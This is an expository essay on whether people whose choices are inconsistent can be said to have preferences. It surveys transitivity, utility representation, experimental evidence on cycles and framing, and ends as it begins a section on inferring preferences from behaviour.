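# Whether Inconsistent People Have Preferences, and What Imagined Ideal Agents Show About It

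## What it means to have a preference, and why inconsistency is a problem

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers tea to coffee favours tea over coffee, whatever she thinks of either alone. Several disciplines rely heavily on the notion. Economists explain what people buy by what they prefer. Decision theorists, who study how beliefs and wants should fit together in a choice, base their account of rationality on preference, and some moral philosophers hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what she prefers. Preference became this important fairly late. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), earlier economists largely agreed that people decide by seeking pleasure. If they mentioned preference at all, they treated it as a by-product, since people prefer whatever pleases them more. Preference became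 the basic notion after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected, in the first years of the twentieth century, that nobody knew how to measure amounts of pleasure, and argued that social scientists should make do with rankings.

Rankings have to be consistent, and people's choices often seem not to be. Francene, for example, is deciding where to go on holiday. Offered two cities at a time, she picks New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles, and Los Angeles over New York. Suppose she knows all three cities, would give the same answers tomorrow, and sincerely says each time that she favours the city she picked. It is hard to say which city she most wants to visit, and there may be no answer.

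### Rankings and numbers

Decision theorists usually start from a relation of weak preference: a person ranks A at least as high as B. Everything else follows by definition. She strictly prefers A to B if she ranks A at least as high as B but does not rank B at least as high as A. She is indifferent between them if she ranks each at least as high as the other. A preference ordering is a weak preference that meets two conditions:

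- Completeness: for any two options A and B, she ranks A at least as high as B, or B at least as high as A.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C.

Francene satisfies completeness, at least for these three cities, because she has a view about every pair, but she violates transitivity. She ranks New York at least as high as San Francisco and San Francisco at least as high as Los Angeles. Transitivity therefore requires her to rank New York at least as high as Los Angeles, but she strictly prefers Los Angeles.

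No set of numbers can describe her either. A utility function is an assignment of numbers to options such that preferred options get higher numbers. Giving New York 3, San Francisco 2 and Los Angeles 1 matches two of her choices and gets the remaining one wrong. Other assignments do no better, because matching all three would require

u(New York) > u(San Francisco) > u(Los Angeles) > u(New York),

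and no number is greater than itself. The failure is an instance of a general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* states for any finite set of options: a utility function represents someone's preferences just in case those preferences are complete and transitive. The numbers in such a function carry only the order. For a traveller who does rank New York first and Los Angeles last, 100, 7 and −4 would serve as well as 3, 2 and 1.

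In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to get numbers that also express how much more someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose Hugo prefers New York to San Francisco and San Francisco to Los Angeles. We offer him a choice between San Francisco for certain and a lottery with New York and Los Angeles as the prizes, and we adjust the chance of New York until he does not mind which he gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, San Francisco lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Los Angeles to New York. On a scale from 0 to 1, San Francisco gets 3/4, which is also the probability-weighted average of the prizes, 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so we could also use a scale from 1 to 5, on which San Francisco gets 4.

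The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem generalises this. Suppose a person's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. First, for any good, middling and bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive to her as the middling one. Second, if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B in its place. Then there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes.

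The theorem applies only to people who meet its condition, and Francene does not. Even for Hugo, it proves only that some function fits his preferences, much as some curve passes through any handful of points on a graph with different horizontal positions. No theorem of this kind can settle whether anything in Hugo's head is that function, or whether he calculates anything. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes formalists, who take a utility function to be only a redescription of a ranking, from realists, who take the strength of a preference to be a psychological fact that the numbers measure. If someone leaves pairs of options unranked, a formalist must give up the claim that she has a unique utility function, while a realist can still hold that she has one, though the theorem no longer proves it. Francene's case is worse, because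 no numbers reproduce her choices on either view.

### Cycles, gaps and other departures from an ordering

Writers often use "inconsistent" or "incoherent" for several conditions that have little in common beyond the missing ordering.

Francene has a cycle: she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People can form cycles without being confused. Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes a buyer comparing three cars. X is the most comfortable, then Y, then Z. Z is the fastest, then X, then Y. Y is the cheapest, then Z, then X. Weighing these criteria against each other is hard, so the buyer takes a shortcut and chooses whichever car of each pair is better on more of them. X then beats Y (on comfort and speed), Y beats Z (on comfort and price), and Z beats X (on speed and price). Francene may have compared her cities in the same way on food, weather and air fares, and each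 step would have been sensible enough.

A gap is a pair of options that a person has not ranked, or cannot. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent person has compared the two and found them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps by what it would take to close them. Some would close in just one way after a little reflection or information. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Still others cannot be closed. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Any creature with a finite mind will have some gaps. The usual theorems cover infinitely many prospects, so, as Wedgwood points out, completeness would require infinitely many preferences, each of which takes some mental effort to represent. Most decision theorists therefore follow Richard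 Jeffrey in requiring only that a person's gaps could be filled without breaking any of the other rules. A cycle fails even this weaker test, because Francene would have to give up a preference she already has, not just add new ones.

Context-dependence means choosing differently because of features that the chooser regards as irrelevant, such as the order in which a menu lists the dishes. The chooser's own view of what is relevant matters, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were an orange as well. Formally, this looks inconsistent, because adding an option she does not want changes her choice among the others. But Erna would defend her choice by saying that she does not want to take the last piece. The philosopher John Broome handles such cases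 by describing the options fully, so that "an apple" and "the last piece of fruit" count as different things. This remedy needs a limit, because if "New York instead of San Francisco" and "New York instead of Los Angeles" also counted as different options, Francene's cycle would disappear, and any other inconsistency could be explained away in the same way. A natural limit is to treat options as the same when the chooser herself sees no difference between them. By that standard, Erna is consistent and Francene is not.

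Preferences also change over time. The online essay *Consistencies as meta-preferences* describes a case like Francene's, in which someone keeps paying for taxis from San Francisco to Berkeley, from Berkeley to San Jose and from San Jose back to San Francisco. She works in San Francisco, lives in Berkeley and spends weekends in San Jose, so her preferences no longer form a cycle once each option includes the day of the week. Other changes lead a person to reverse her earlier preferences. Someone might prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. Her current ranking of dated apples can be complete and transitive. But if her taste for immediate apples persists, on day 50 she will want the single apple instead. The standard economic model of delay excludes this pattern. It divides the value of a good by (1 + r) for each day of waiting, where r is a fixed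 discount rate, so the ratio between the value of two apples and the value of one apple a day earlier stays the same however far off both are.

Weakness of will, finally, is a mismatch between judgement and action. Wedgwood mentions a coffee drinker who likes cream but chooses black coffee on doctor's orders. She is not being inconsistent, because liking and choosing are different things, although ordinary English uses "prefer" for both. If she pours the cream anyway, while judging that she had better not, she is weak-willed. Her judgements may still form a consistent ordering, and an observer who recorded only her choices might find a different consistent ordering that ranks cream first.

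### An argument that people have no preferences

Put the idea of an ordering together with the facts about people, and a sceptical argument follows:

1. To have preferences over some options is to have an ordering of them.
2. People's choices and attitudes fit no ordering.
3. So people have no preferences.

The conclusion sounds absurd, but the argument is valid, and each premise has serious support.

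But premise 1 is too strong as it stands. Suppose a person must choose among five objects and knows that she prefers A to each of the others, but has never considered how the others compare. She has no complete ordering of the five, but it would be strange to deny for that reason that she prefers A. The sceptic can instead adopt Jeffrey's weaker condition, which requires only that her preferences could be extended to a complete ordering. People with gaps in their preferences can meet this condition, but Francene still can't.

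Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of mind and language, used a comparison with measurement to explain why a cycle is so much more damaging. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number on a ruler meant, so we interpret the phrase in a way that makes it transitive. He thought the same of "preferred to". If someone seems to find three sticks each longer than the next, all the way round, they have measured badly. Similarly, someone who seems to find a person with cyclic preferences has presumably misread that person. Cyclic preferences also give Francene no guidance when she considers all three cities at once, since for each city there is another that she prefers.

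The analogy with length is weaker than it looks. A stick's length has little use apart from the whole scale, but a single preference is useful by itself. If we know that Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, we can predict which flight she will take when those two are the only ones left, and explain her choice afterwards, despite the inconsistency involving Los Angeles. Many of those who insist on transitivity also treat it as a standard that people can fail to meet. The money-pump arguments examined in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) aim to show that cyclic preferences are irrational because someone who has them would pay to trade in a circle. She would pay because she prefers each thing to the one she gives up for it. If she had no preferences, there would be nothing to exploit or criticise, so anyone who argues this way has already rejected premise 1. Some philosophers,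 including Baumann in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), even deny that rationality always requires transitivity.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and parts of it have been tested. The psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined Amos Tversky's 1969 study of intransitive preference and more than twenty others, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking. That would weaken the premise but not refute it, since context-dependence can also leave a person's choices without an ordering. The premise is also ambiguous in scope. If Francene is inconsistent only about three cities, the argument implies that she has no preferences among those cities, but it doesn't affect her preference for a holiday over a toothache. To conclude that people have no preferences at all, the sceptic must show that they are inconsistent about nearly everything.

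### Four accounts of what a preference is

How far the argument gets depends on what makes it true that someone prefers one thing to another. There are four main proposals.

On the simplest account, a preference is a pattern of choice. To prefer New York to San Francisco is to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are on offer. Completeness then follows almost automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Francene has three preferences on this account, and they form a cycle. But on one standard version of the definition, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she ever chooses X from a set that contains Y. If Francene picks New York when she sees all three cities together, she has chosen New York with Los Angeles available, and Los Angeles with New York available. This definition therefore counts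 her as indifferent between them, although she never felt or said that she was.

Others identify a preference with a mental comparison. Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, sets out two versions of this view. On the first, preferring is just a relation between separate attitudes. Sam's preference for one thing over another consists only in his being very pleased about the first and slightly pleased about the second. If there is only a single scale of being pleased, cycles cannot arise at any one moment, for the same reason that no numbers can represent Francene's preferences. On the second version, preferring is a separate mental episode, an impression that one thing is better than another. Francene could have three such impressions that form a cycle.

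On a third account, having a preference consists in the best interpretation of one's behaviour including it. According to Wedgwood, a good interpretation agrees with the observed choices, makes the person's preferences obey the axioms and her choices follow her preferences as far as possible, and credits her with wants that are broadly normal for someone in her circumstances. These aims conflict in Francene's case. An interpreter can respect all three of her choices and accept that her preferences form a cycle, or treat one choice as a slip and recover an ordering. Wedgwood objects that this account establishes at most that people behave as if they had the preferences in question.

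The last account identifies a person's preferences with those an improved version of her would have. The philosopher Richard Arneson defines someone's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, calm and clear-headed, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. If Francene would then rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third, that is her preference, and her actual cycle is only a poor indication of it. A defender of this account can grant premise 2 about people as they are and still reject the conclusion. But the defender is assuming that there is one order she would settle on.

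### Behaviourism and mentalism in economics

The first two accounts have been rivals in economics since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of the consumer by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He began by assuming that someone who chooses one batch of goods over a second does not also choose the second over the first. From this restriction on choices, he set out to derive the standard results about demand without mentioning what consumers feel or want. Historians disagree about how much of a behaviourist Samuelson was. Some later economists certainly were behaviourists, including Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who in 2008 published a defence of what they called "mindless economics".

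*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) distinguishes two views of preferences and beliefs. Behaviourists treat them as constructs that redescribe what people do. Mentalists think they are as real as electrons and magnetic fields, which physicists can't observe directly either. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, and their main point is that the evidence for a theory is different from its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, economists may have only choices as evidence and still be learning about minds. An example from Guala shows why the distinction is needed. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes there too, because he likes it better. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. We can't infer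 their preferences from their behaviour without knowing their beliefs, or infer their beliefs from it without knowing their preferences.

The best case for the behavioural reading is that it covers choices made in many different ways, and this case does not depend on any suspicion of mental states. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation, or after long calculation. Daniel Hausman, a leading mentalist, takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, a judgement of which option is better given every relevant consideration. Many ordinary choices involve no such judgement. A theory that leaves open what causes choices still covers them, and researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons. Thoma also responds to the pizzeria example. Economists may describe the options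 as the chooser sees them, so that Tony is not choosing between two open restaurants, and can still hold that preferring is choosing.

This generality holds only if the choices are consistent. Francene's are not, so on Thoma's reading the theory does not apply to her. This result is milder than the sceptic's, because Thoma thinks our everyday explanations of what people do rely on broader attitudes, such as a desire for coffee, and Francene can have any number of those. She may want good food, sunshine and a cheap flight, and lack only the finely specified ranking that decision theorists call preference.

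Dietrich and List report that Samir Okasha favours the mentalist reading of decision theory when economists use it to explain choices and the behaviourist reading when they use it to prescribe them. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, doubts that there is a sharp line between the two camps. Mentalists such as Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by the role they play in producing action, and Clarke argues that hypotheses about states identified this way reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs.

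Guala rejects both readings. He takes preferences to be dispositions to choose, given certain beliefs, and holds that very different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition. His example is a hiring committee in which one member ranks Smith above Jones above Brown, another ranks Brown above Smith above Jones, and the third ranks Jones above Brown above Smith. When they vote on the candidates in pairs, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's choices form the same cycle as Francene's, even though each member's ranking is consistent. Francene's cycle might come from a mental shortcut, in which case weighing the three cities more carefully could leave her with a ranking. The committee's cycle comes from its voting rule, so more careful thought about the candidates won't remove it unless a member changes her mind.

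## How inconsistent people's choices are

Psychologists and economists have been testing the sceptic's second premise since the 1950s. In the early experiments they looked for cycles, but chance could explain any they found. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) listed seven of these failed attempts, then designed a set of options that ought to lead some people into a cycle.

### Tversky's gambles

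The options were five gambles. Each paid a prize if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number, but the chance of winning only as the size of the black area. The discs for neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and go for the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The discs for a and e clearly differ, so he expected the same people to choose e over a. Together, these choices form a cycle. The rule behind them can be sensible. An employer who cares most about intelligence, but knows that test scores are unreliable, might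 hire the candidate with the higher score unless the two scores are within three points, and then hire the more experienced one.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

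People who face the same choice repeatedly do not always answer the same way, so a single cycle proves little. Tversky counted a student as preferring A to B if he chose A more than half the time. Write p(A, B) for the proportion of times that a person chooses A from the pair. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that

if p(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A, C) ≥ 1/2.

Six of the eight students in Tversky's experiment violated transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another explained afterwards that he had chosen the higher prize when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he answered, "I do not think so, but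 I am not sure." After Tversky explained transitivity to them, the students were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

We can still tell whether these eight students had cycles, but we can't infer how common cycles are, because Tversky had screened the students. He said he wanted to find out whether reliable cycles could occur, and under what conditions. In a single session with 36 new, unscreened students, 13 showed the pattern. When he doubled the steps between the chances of winning, only 6 of the same students did.

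### Switching between consistent rankings

A hiring committee can vote in a cycle although each member has a consistent ranking, and one person can do much the same over time. Suppose that Ines, unlike Francene, keeps changing her mind about where to go on holiday. She has three rankings, and each is in force a third of the time:

- New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles
- San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York
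- Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco

Suppose a person's preferences among three cities change over time but are transitive at every moment. If we ask her often enough, she may choose New York over San Francisco 2/3 of the time, San Francisco over Los Angeles 2/3 of the time, and Los Angeles over New York 2/3 of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe an academic adviser whose choices of meeting place have the same frequencies. She teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearest to the classroom where she has just taught.

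Switching of this kind can explain only so much. A ranking of A, B and C can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", since agreeing with all three would be a cycle. So however a person moves between rankings, her frequencies must satisfy

p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2.

Psychologists call this the triangle inequality. Ines's frequencies add up to exactly 2. Tversky's student with the 15% figure chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, which adds up to 2.15. That is over the limit, but he made each choice only 20 times, so he could have exceeded it by luck even if his underlying frequencies were within it. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that luck would produce a departure as large as his about a third of the time. Six of the eight students exceeded the limit for at least one set of three options, but only one did so by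 a statistically significant margin.

The same researchers then checked 107 sets of pooled data from other experiments. They found four significant violations, when chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5% threshold. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, updating the prizes for inflation and adding two new sets of gambles. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both sets with cash prizes, and none did when the prizes were things like sandwiches and film rentals. To check that their test was strong enough to detect violations, the researchers simulated 1,000 people whose choice frequencies broke the limits, and the test detected 77% of them.

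Tversky's original statistics were also flawed. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that, with the correct test, only one student's violation of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues used more accurate methods in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) and put the number at three. They also point out that for five of the eight students, a model that obeys weak stochastic transitivity and a model that violates it both fit the data well, so 20 choices per pair are often too few to tell which is right. Their summary of four replications is less favourable to transitivity than the work of Regenwetter and colleagues. In Bayesian analyses comparing a transitive model with an unrestricted one, the choices of about a quarter of the participants were strong evidence against the triangle inequality, although some of these participants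 came from screened groups.

### Cycles and errors

Birnbaum showed in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) that someone can satisfy the triangle inequality without being transitive. Suppose a person makes the same three choices in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three choices. Every round contains a cycle, but the three frequencies are 0.66 each and add up to 1.98, which is below the inequality's limit of 2. The test can't detect the cycles because it uses only the overall frequencies, not which choices occurred together.

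Birnbaum also doubted the test's assumption that each answer is statistically independent of the ones before it. In the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, he found that 15 of the 18 students answered more similarly in rounds close together in time than in rounds far apart, which suggests that people hold a ranking for a while and then drift to another. Even so, he agreed that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming". In an earlier study with 327 participants, he and a colleague estimated that about 1% had truly cyclic preferences among three such gambles.

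Birnbaum's own method uses repetition to measure error. Participants face every choice twice within a short session, mixed in with many other choices, and Birnbaum assumes that their real preference does not change in that time. If they pick the wrong option with probability e, their two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), because exactly one answer must be an error. Someone whose answers differ on 18% of repeated choices therefore has an error rate of 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Researchers can then use the error rates to test whether a person's cycles are more frequent than errors alone would make them.

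Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found gambles that were better at producing cycles. One of their sets has three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes. X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If we play them separately, X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna reported that a cycle could be the most common pattern. When Birnbaum reanalysed their data, he estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were the cycle that this rule predicts and about 18% were the opposite cycle.

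*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) describes how he then gave these gambles to 22 people over 30 sessions each. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and fourteen changed their real preferences between sessions. So when people look inconsistent over several weeks, the more common reason is that they changed their minds, but a minority do have cyclic preferences, at least with gambles built to produce them.

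Response times offer another way to separate cycles from noise. People usually decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when one option appeals to them much more than the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, built a test on these regularities. For someone who chooses X over Y in most trials, they count the choices of each option made before a deadline, such as one second. If X was chosen at least as often as Y at every possible deadline, and more often at some, they conclude that the person prefers X, whatever form the noise takes. If Y is ahead at any deadline, they draw no conclusion.

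Ines's kind of switching should not produce a full cycle on this test, because the test concerns her average strength of preference. If her utilities for the three cities vary from day to day, each city still has an average utility, and these averages, like any numbers, cannot form a cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. All three preferences passed the test, so the researchers count this as a real cycle. Another participant had a similar cycle (55%, 80% and 60%), but one of the pairs failed.

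A loop is a series of gambles that leads back to its starting point. In the larger experiment, with 60 people, the researchers could establish every preference in about 21% of the possible loops. Of these, 19% were cycles, which is roughly 4 cycles for every 100 possible loops. In the other experiment, with 30 people, they could establish every preference in 54% of the loops, and 14% of those were cycles. The researchers treat their figures as a minimum, because a loop in which they could not establish every preference may also be a cycle.

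They describe their evidence as conclusive. It is strong, but it depends on the assumption that, for a given person and pair of options, a stronger preference always brings a faster answer. That assumption would fail for someone who answers slowly on days when she cares most. Both experiments also used gambles that the original researchers had picked to study cycles. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in three new experiments, but participants' choices were transitive much more often when the display helped them judge each option as a whole. Comparing options feature by feature, as Tversky's students did, seems to produce many of the cycles.

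### Ownership, prices, anchors and wording

Someone whose choices depend on things she herself considers irrelevant also lacks an ordering, even if her choices never form a cycle. These effects are larger and easier to produce than cycles.

In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half of a class of 44 Cornell students. The campus shop sold the same mugs for $6. The students could then trade. Because the researchers had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half of the 22 mugs should have been sold, but no more than four were sold in any of the four rounds. The median owner asked $5.25 for a mug, while the median non-owner would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. To test whether this gap arose because buyers had to spend their own money, the researchers ran another version that included students who owned nothing and chose between receiving a mug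 and receiving cash. Like the owners, these students would go home with either a mug or money, but they valued the mug at $3.12 and the owners valued it at $7.12.

Many researchers have found this gap between buying and selling prices, and a 2014 meta-analysis by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt put the selling price at about three times the buying price on average across all kinds of goods. But in 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made the gap for mugs disappear by training participants thoroughly, giving them paid practice and keeping their answers anonymous. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden later confirmed this result for mugs, but still found a gap for lotteries using the same procedure. Experienced traders are also less reluctant to give up what they have. When John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two similar collectibles and offered to swap it for the other,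 nearly half of the dealers accepted, but fewer than a quarter of the ordinary collectors did.

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered the effect in 1971 using pairs of bets, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 (and otherwise losing $1) and a 33% chance of winning $16 (and otherwise losing $2). Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safe bet. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect was an artefact of careless experiments. They paid participants according to their answers, but those who chose the safe bet still put a higher price on the long shot about 70% of the time. The effect also appeared among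 gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

If people's stated prices are accurate, a reversal implies a cycle. Suppose Hugo chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but says the long shot is worth exactly $5 to him and the safe bet exactly $3.50. Then he prefers the safe bet to the long shot, is indifferent between the long shot and $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and is indifferent between $3.50 and the safe bet. But Hugo may just have named too high a price. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also offering people a choice between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices. Only about 10% of the reversals involved a cycle among choices. In most of the rest, people had priced the long shot above the sum for which they would actually give it up. Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, reproduced the standard pattern and found that people take longer over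 choices that end in a reversal. They attribute the pattern to overpricing and imprecise evaluation of the bets. It matters little to the sceptic's premise which explanation is right, because someone who ranks the bets one way when choosing and the other way when pricing has no single ranking that fits both sets of answers.

An arbitrary number can change how much people say they would pay for something. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But the digits left much of the students' ranking of the products unchanged. Almost everyone valued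 the keyboard more than a trackball, and a fine bottle of wine more than an ordinary one.

Anchoring has replicated less well than the other effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak anchoring in a series of similar experiments in 2012. A later meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect on average. Anchors probably do shift what people say they will pay, but the keyboard figures are a poor guide to how much.

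The most famous of these experiments concerns a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) offered one group of students a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. No student saw both versions, but if the two groups were alike, the 50-point drop implies that at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version.

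In 2014 Richard Klein and a large group of collaborators repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants and found the effect again, at a little over half its original size. It is less clear whether the effect shows inconsistency. David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case they are not comparing the same outcomes and may be consistent. The effect vanished in his experiments when he wrote "exactly 200". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson made the same change and still found the effect. Ambiguity may account for some of the difference between the groups, but probably not all of it.

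### How orderly random choice can look

A person's choices can form a cycle or fit a ranking without coming from preferences that do the same. Suppose someone decides between A and B, B and C, and A and C by tossing a coin each time. Six of the eight possible results match a ranking, and the other two are cycles. So a person with no preferences among these options will look transitive three times in four.

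People may do something similar to tossing a coin, though few actually toss one. A traveller comparing two cities might recall one day she spent in each and pick the city where she had the better day. The next time she compares them, she may recall different days. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, worked out how often this procedure produces a cycle among three options. If she recalls new days for every comparison, the probability is at most 8/27, or about 30%. If Ines drew one of her three rankings afresh for each choice, she would form a cycle a third of the time, the maximum for people who switch between rankings.

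Some procedures produce far fewer cycles than coin tosses. Suppose the traveller's days in all three cities are equally varied, and she remembers the day she used in the previous comparison but none from before that. She compares a day in A with a day in B, then the same day in B with a day in C, then the same day in C with a new day in A. She forms a cycle only if the four days, in the order she recalled them, get steadily worse or steadily better. Four days can fall in 24 different orders, so the probability is 2/24, or 1/12. If a salesman who wants a quick decision chooses the order of the comparisons, and each option has only two possible outcomes, the probability of a cycle is at most 1/16. Rubinstein and Segal conclude that seeing few cycles does not prove that people have transitive preferences and occasionally make mistakes.

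Their warning applies mainly to small sets of options and single rounds of choice. Five options make ten pairs, and tossing a coin for each pair can produce 1,024 sets of choices, of which 120 match a ranking. Someone tossing coins would therefore look fully transitive about 12% of the time, and this figure approaches zero as the number of options grows. Repeating the choices makes random choice even easier to detect. Of the 327 people in Birnbaum's earlier study, 183 gave the same answer twice on at least nine of ten choices, which someone tossing coins would do about 1% of the time. These people were not choosing at random, although some could still have been sampling as the traveller does, since a city whose days are nearly all better will win nearly every comparison.

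### How much of daily choice is affected

Very little of this evidence comes from ordinary life, and what there is suggests that cycles account for little of the inconsistency. Economists say that a household contradicts itself directly if it buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, and later buys the other when the first would have been cheaper. Less obvious contradictions involve a chain of three or more baskets, and only these depend on transitivity. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) finds that they make up 7.7% of households' violations on average. The rest are direct conflicts between two purchases, some of which may be errors, while others may be changes of taste between shopping trips, like Ines's.

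Figures for whole groups of consumers can be misleading as well. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), 31 people chose between snacks. If their choices are pooled as though one person had made them, that person looks very inconsistent. In 42% of the 680 possible triples of snacks, the pooled choices violate a strict version of stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A is usually chosen over B, and B over C, then A is chosen over C at least as often as in either of those pairs. Fruit Snacks, M&M's and KitKats violate even the weak version. But differences between people's tastes are enough to explain every violation, so none of them is evidence that any individual was inconsistent.

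The laboratory effects also come from a narrow range of choices. Tversky's neighbouring gambles differ by 25 cents and one twenty-fourth of a disc. The bets in preference reversals are close in value, and hardly any of the business students had a settled idea of what a cordless keyboard was worth to them. In cases like these a small influence is enough to change the answer, and people may work out their answer only when someone asks. The experiments give no reason to think that owning a mug would make a student prefer it to a month's rent, or that rewording a question would make Francene prefer a toothache to a holiday.

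The sceptic's second premise is therefore true in one sense. Hardly anyone's choices fit a single ranking of everything, at every time and under every description. The effects of wording and pricing are well enough established to show this, even without evidence of cycles. But the sceptic's argument requires people to be inconsistent about nearly everything, and the evidence falls well short of that. It concerns close comparisons, unfamiliar goods and exact amounts of money. People face many such choices in daily life, such as which insurance policy to buy or how much to pay for a second-hand car, but they would make a great many other choices the same way however we asked.

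## What behaviour alone can show about preferences

Even if someone would always make the same choices, we can still be unsure what she prefers. Tony and Vincent had opposite preferences but went to the same pizzeria because their beliefs differed. Errors and biases can hide a preference in the same way, and we may not be able to tell from the choices alone which of them influenced her.

### A machine with two buttons

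Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines could learn what people want, illustrates the problem in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* with a machine whose whole program we know. It keeps pressing button 0 until an outsider presses a separate button, X. Then it keeps pressing button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. It shuts down after many turns.

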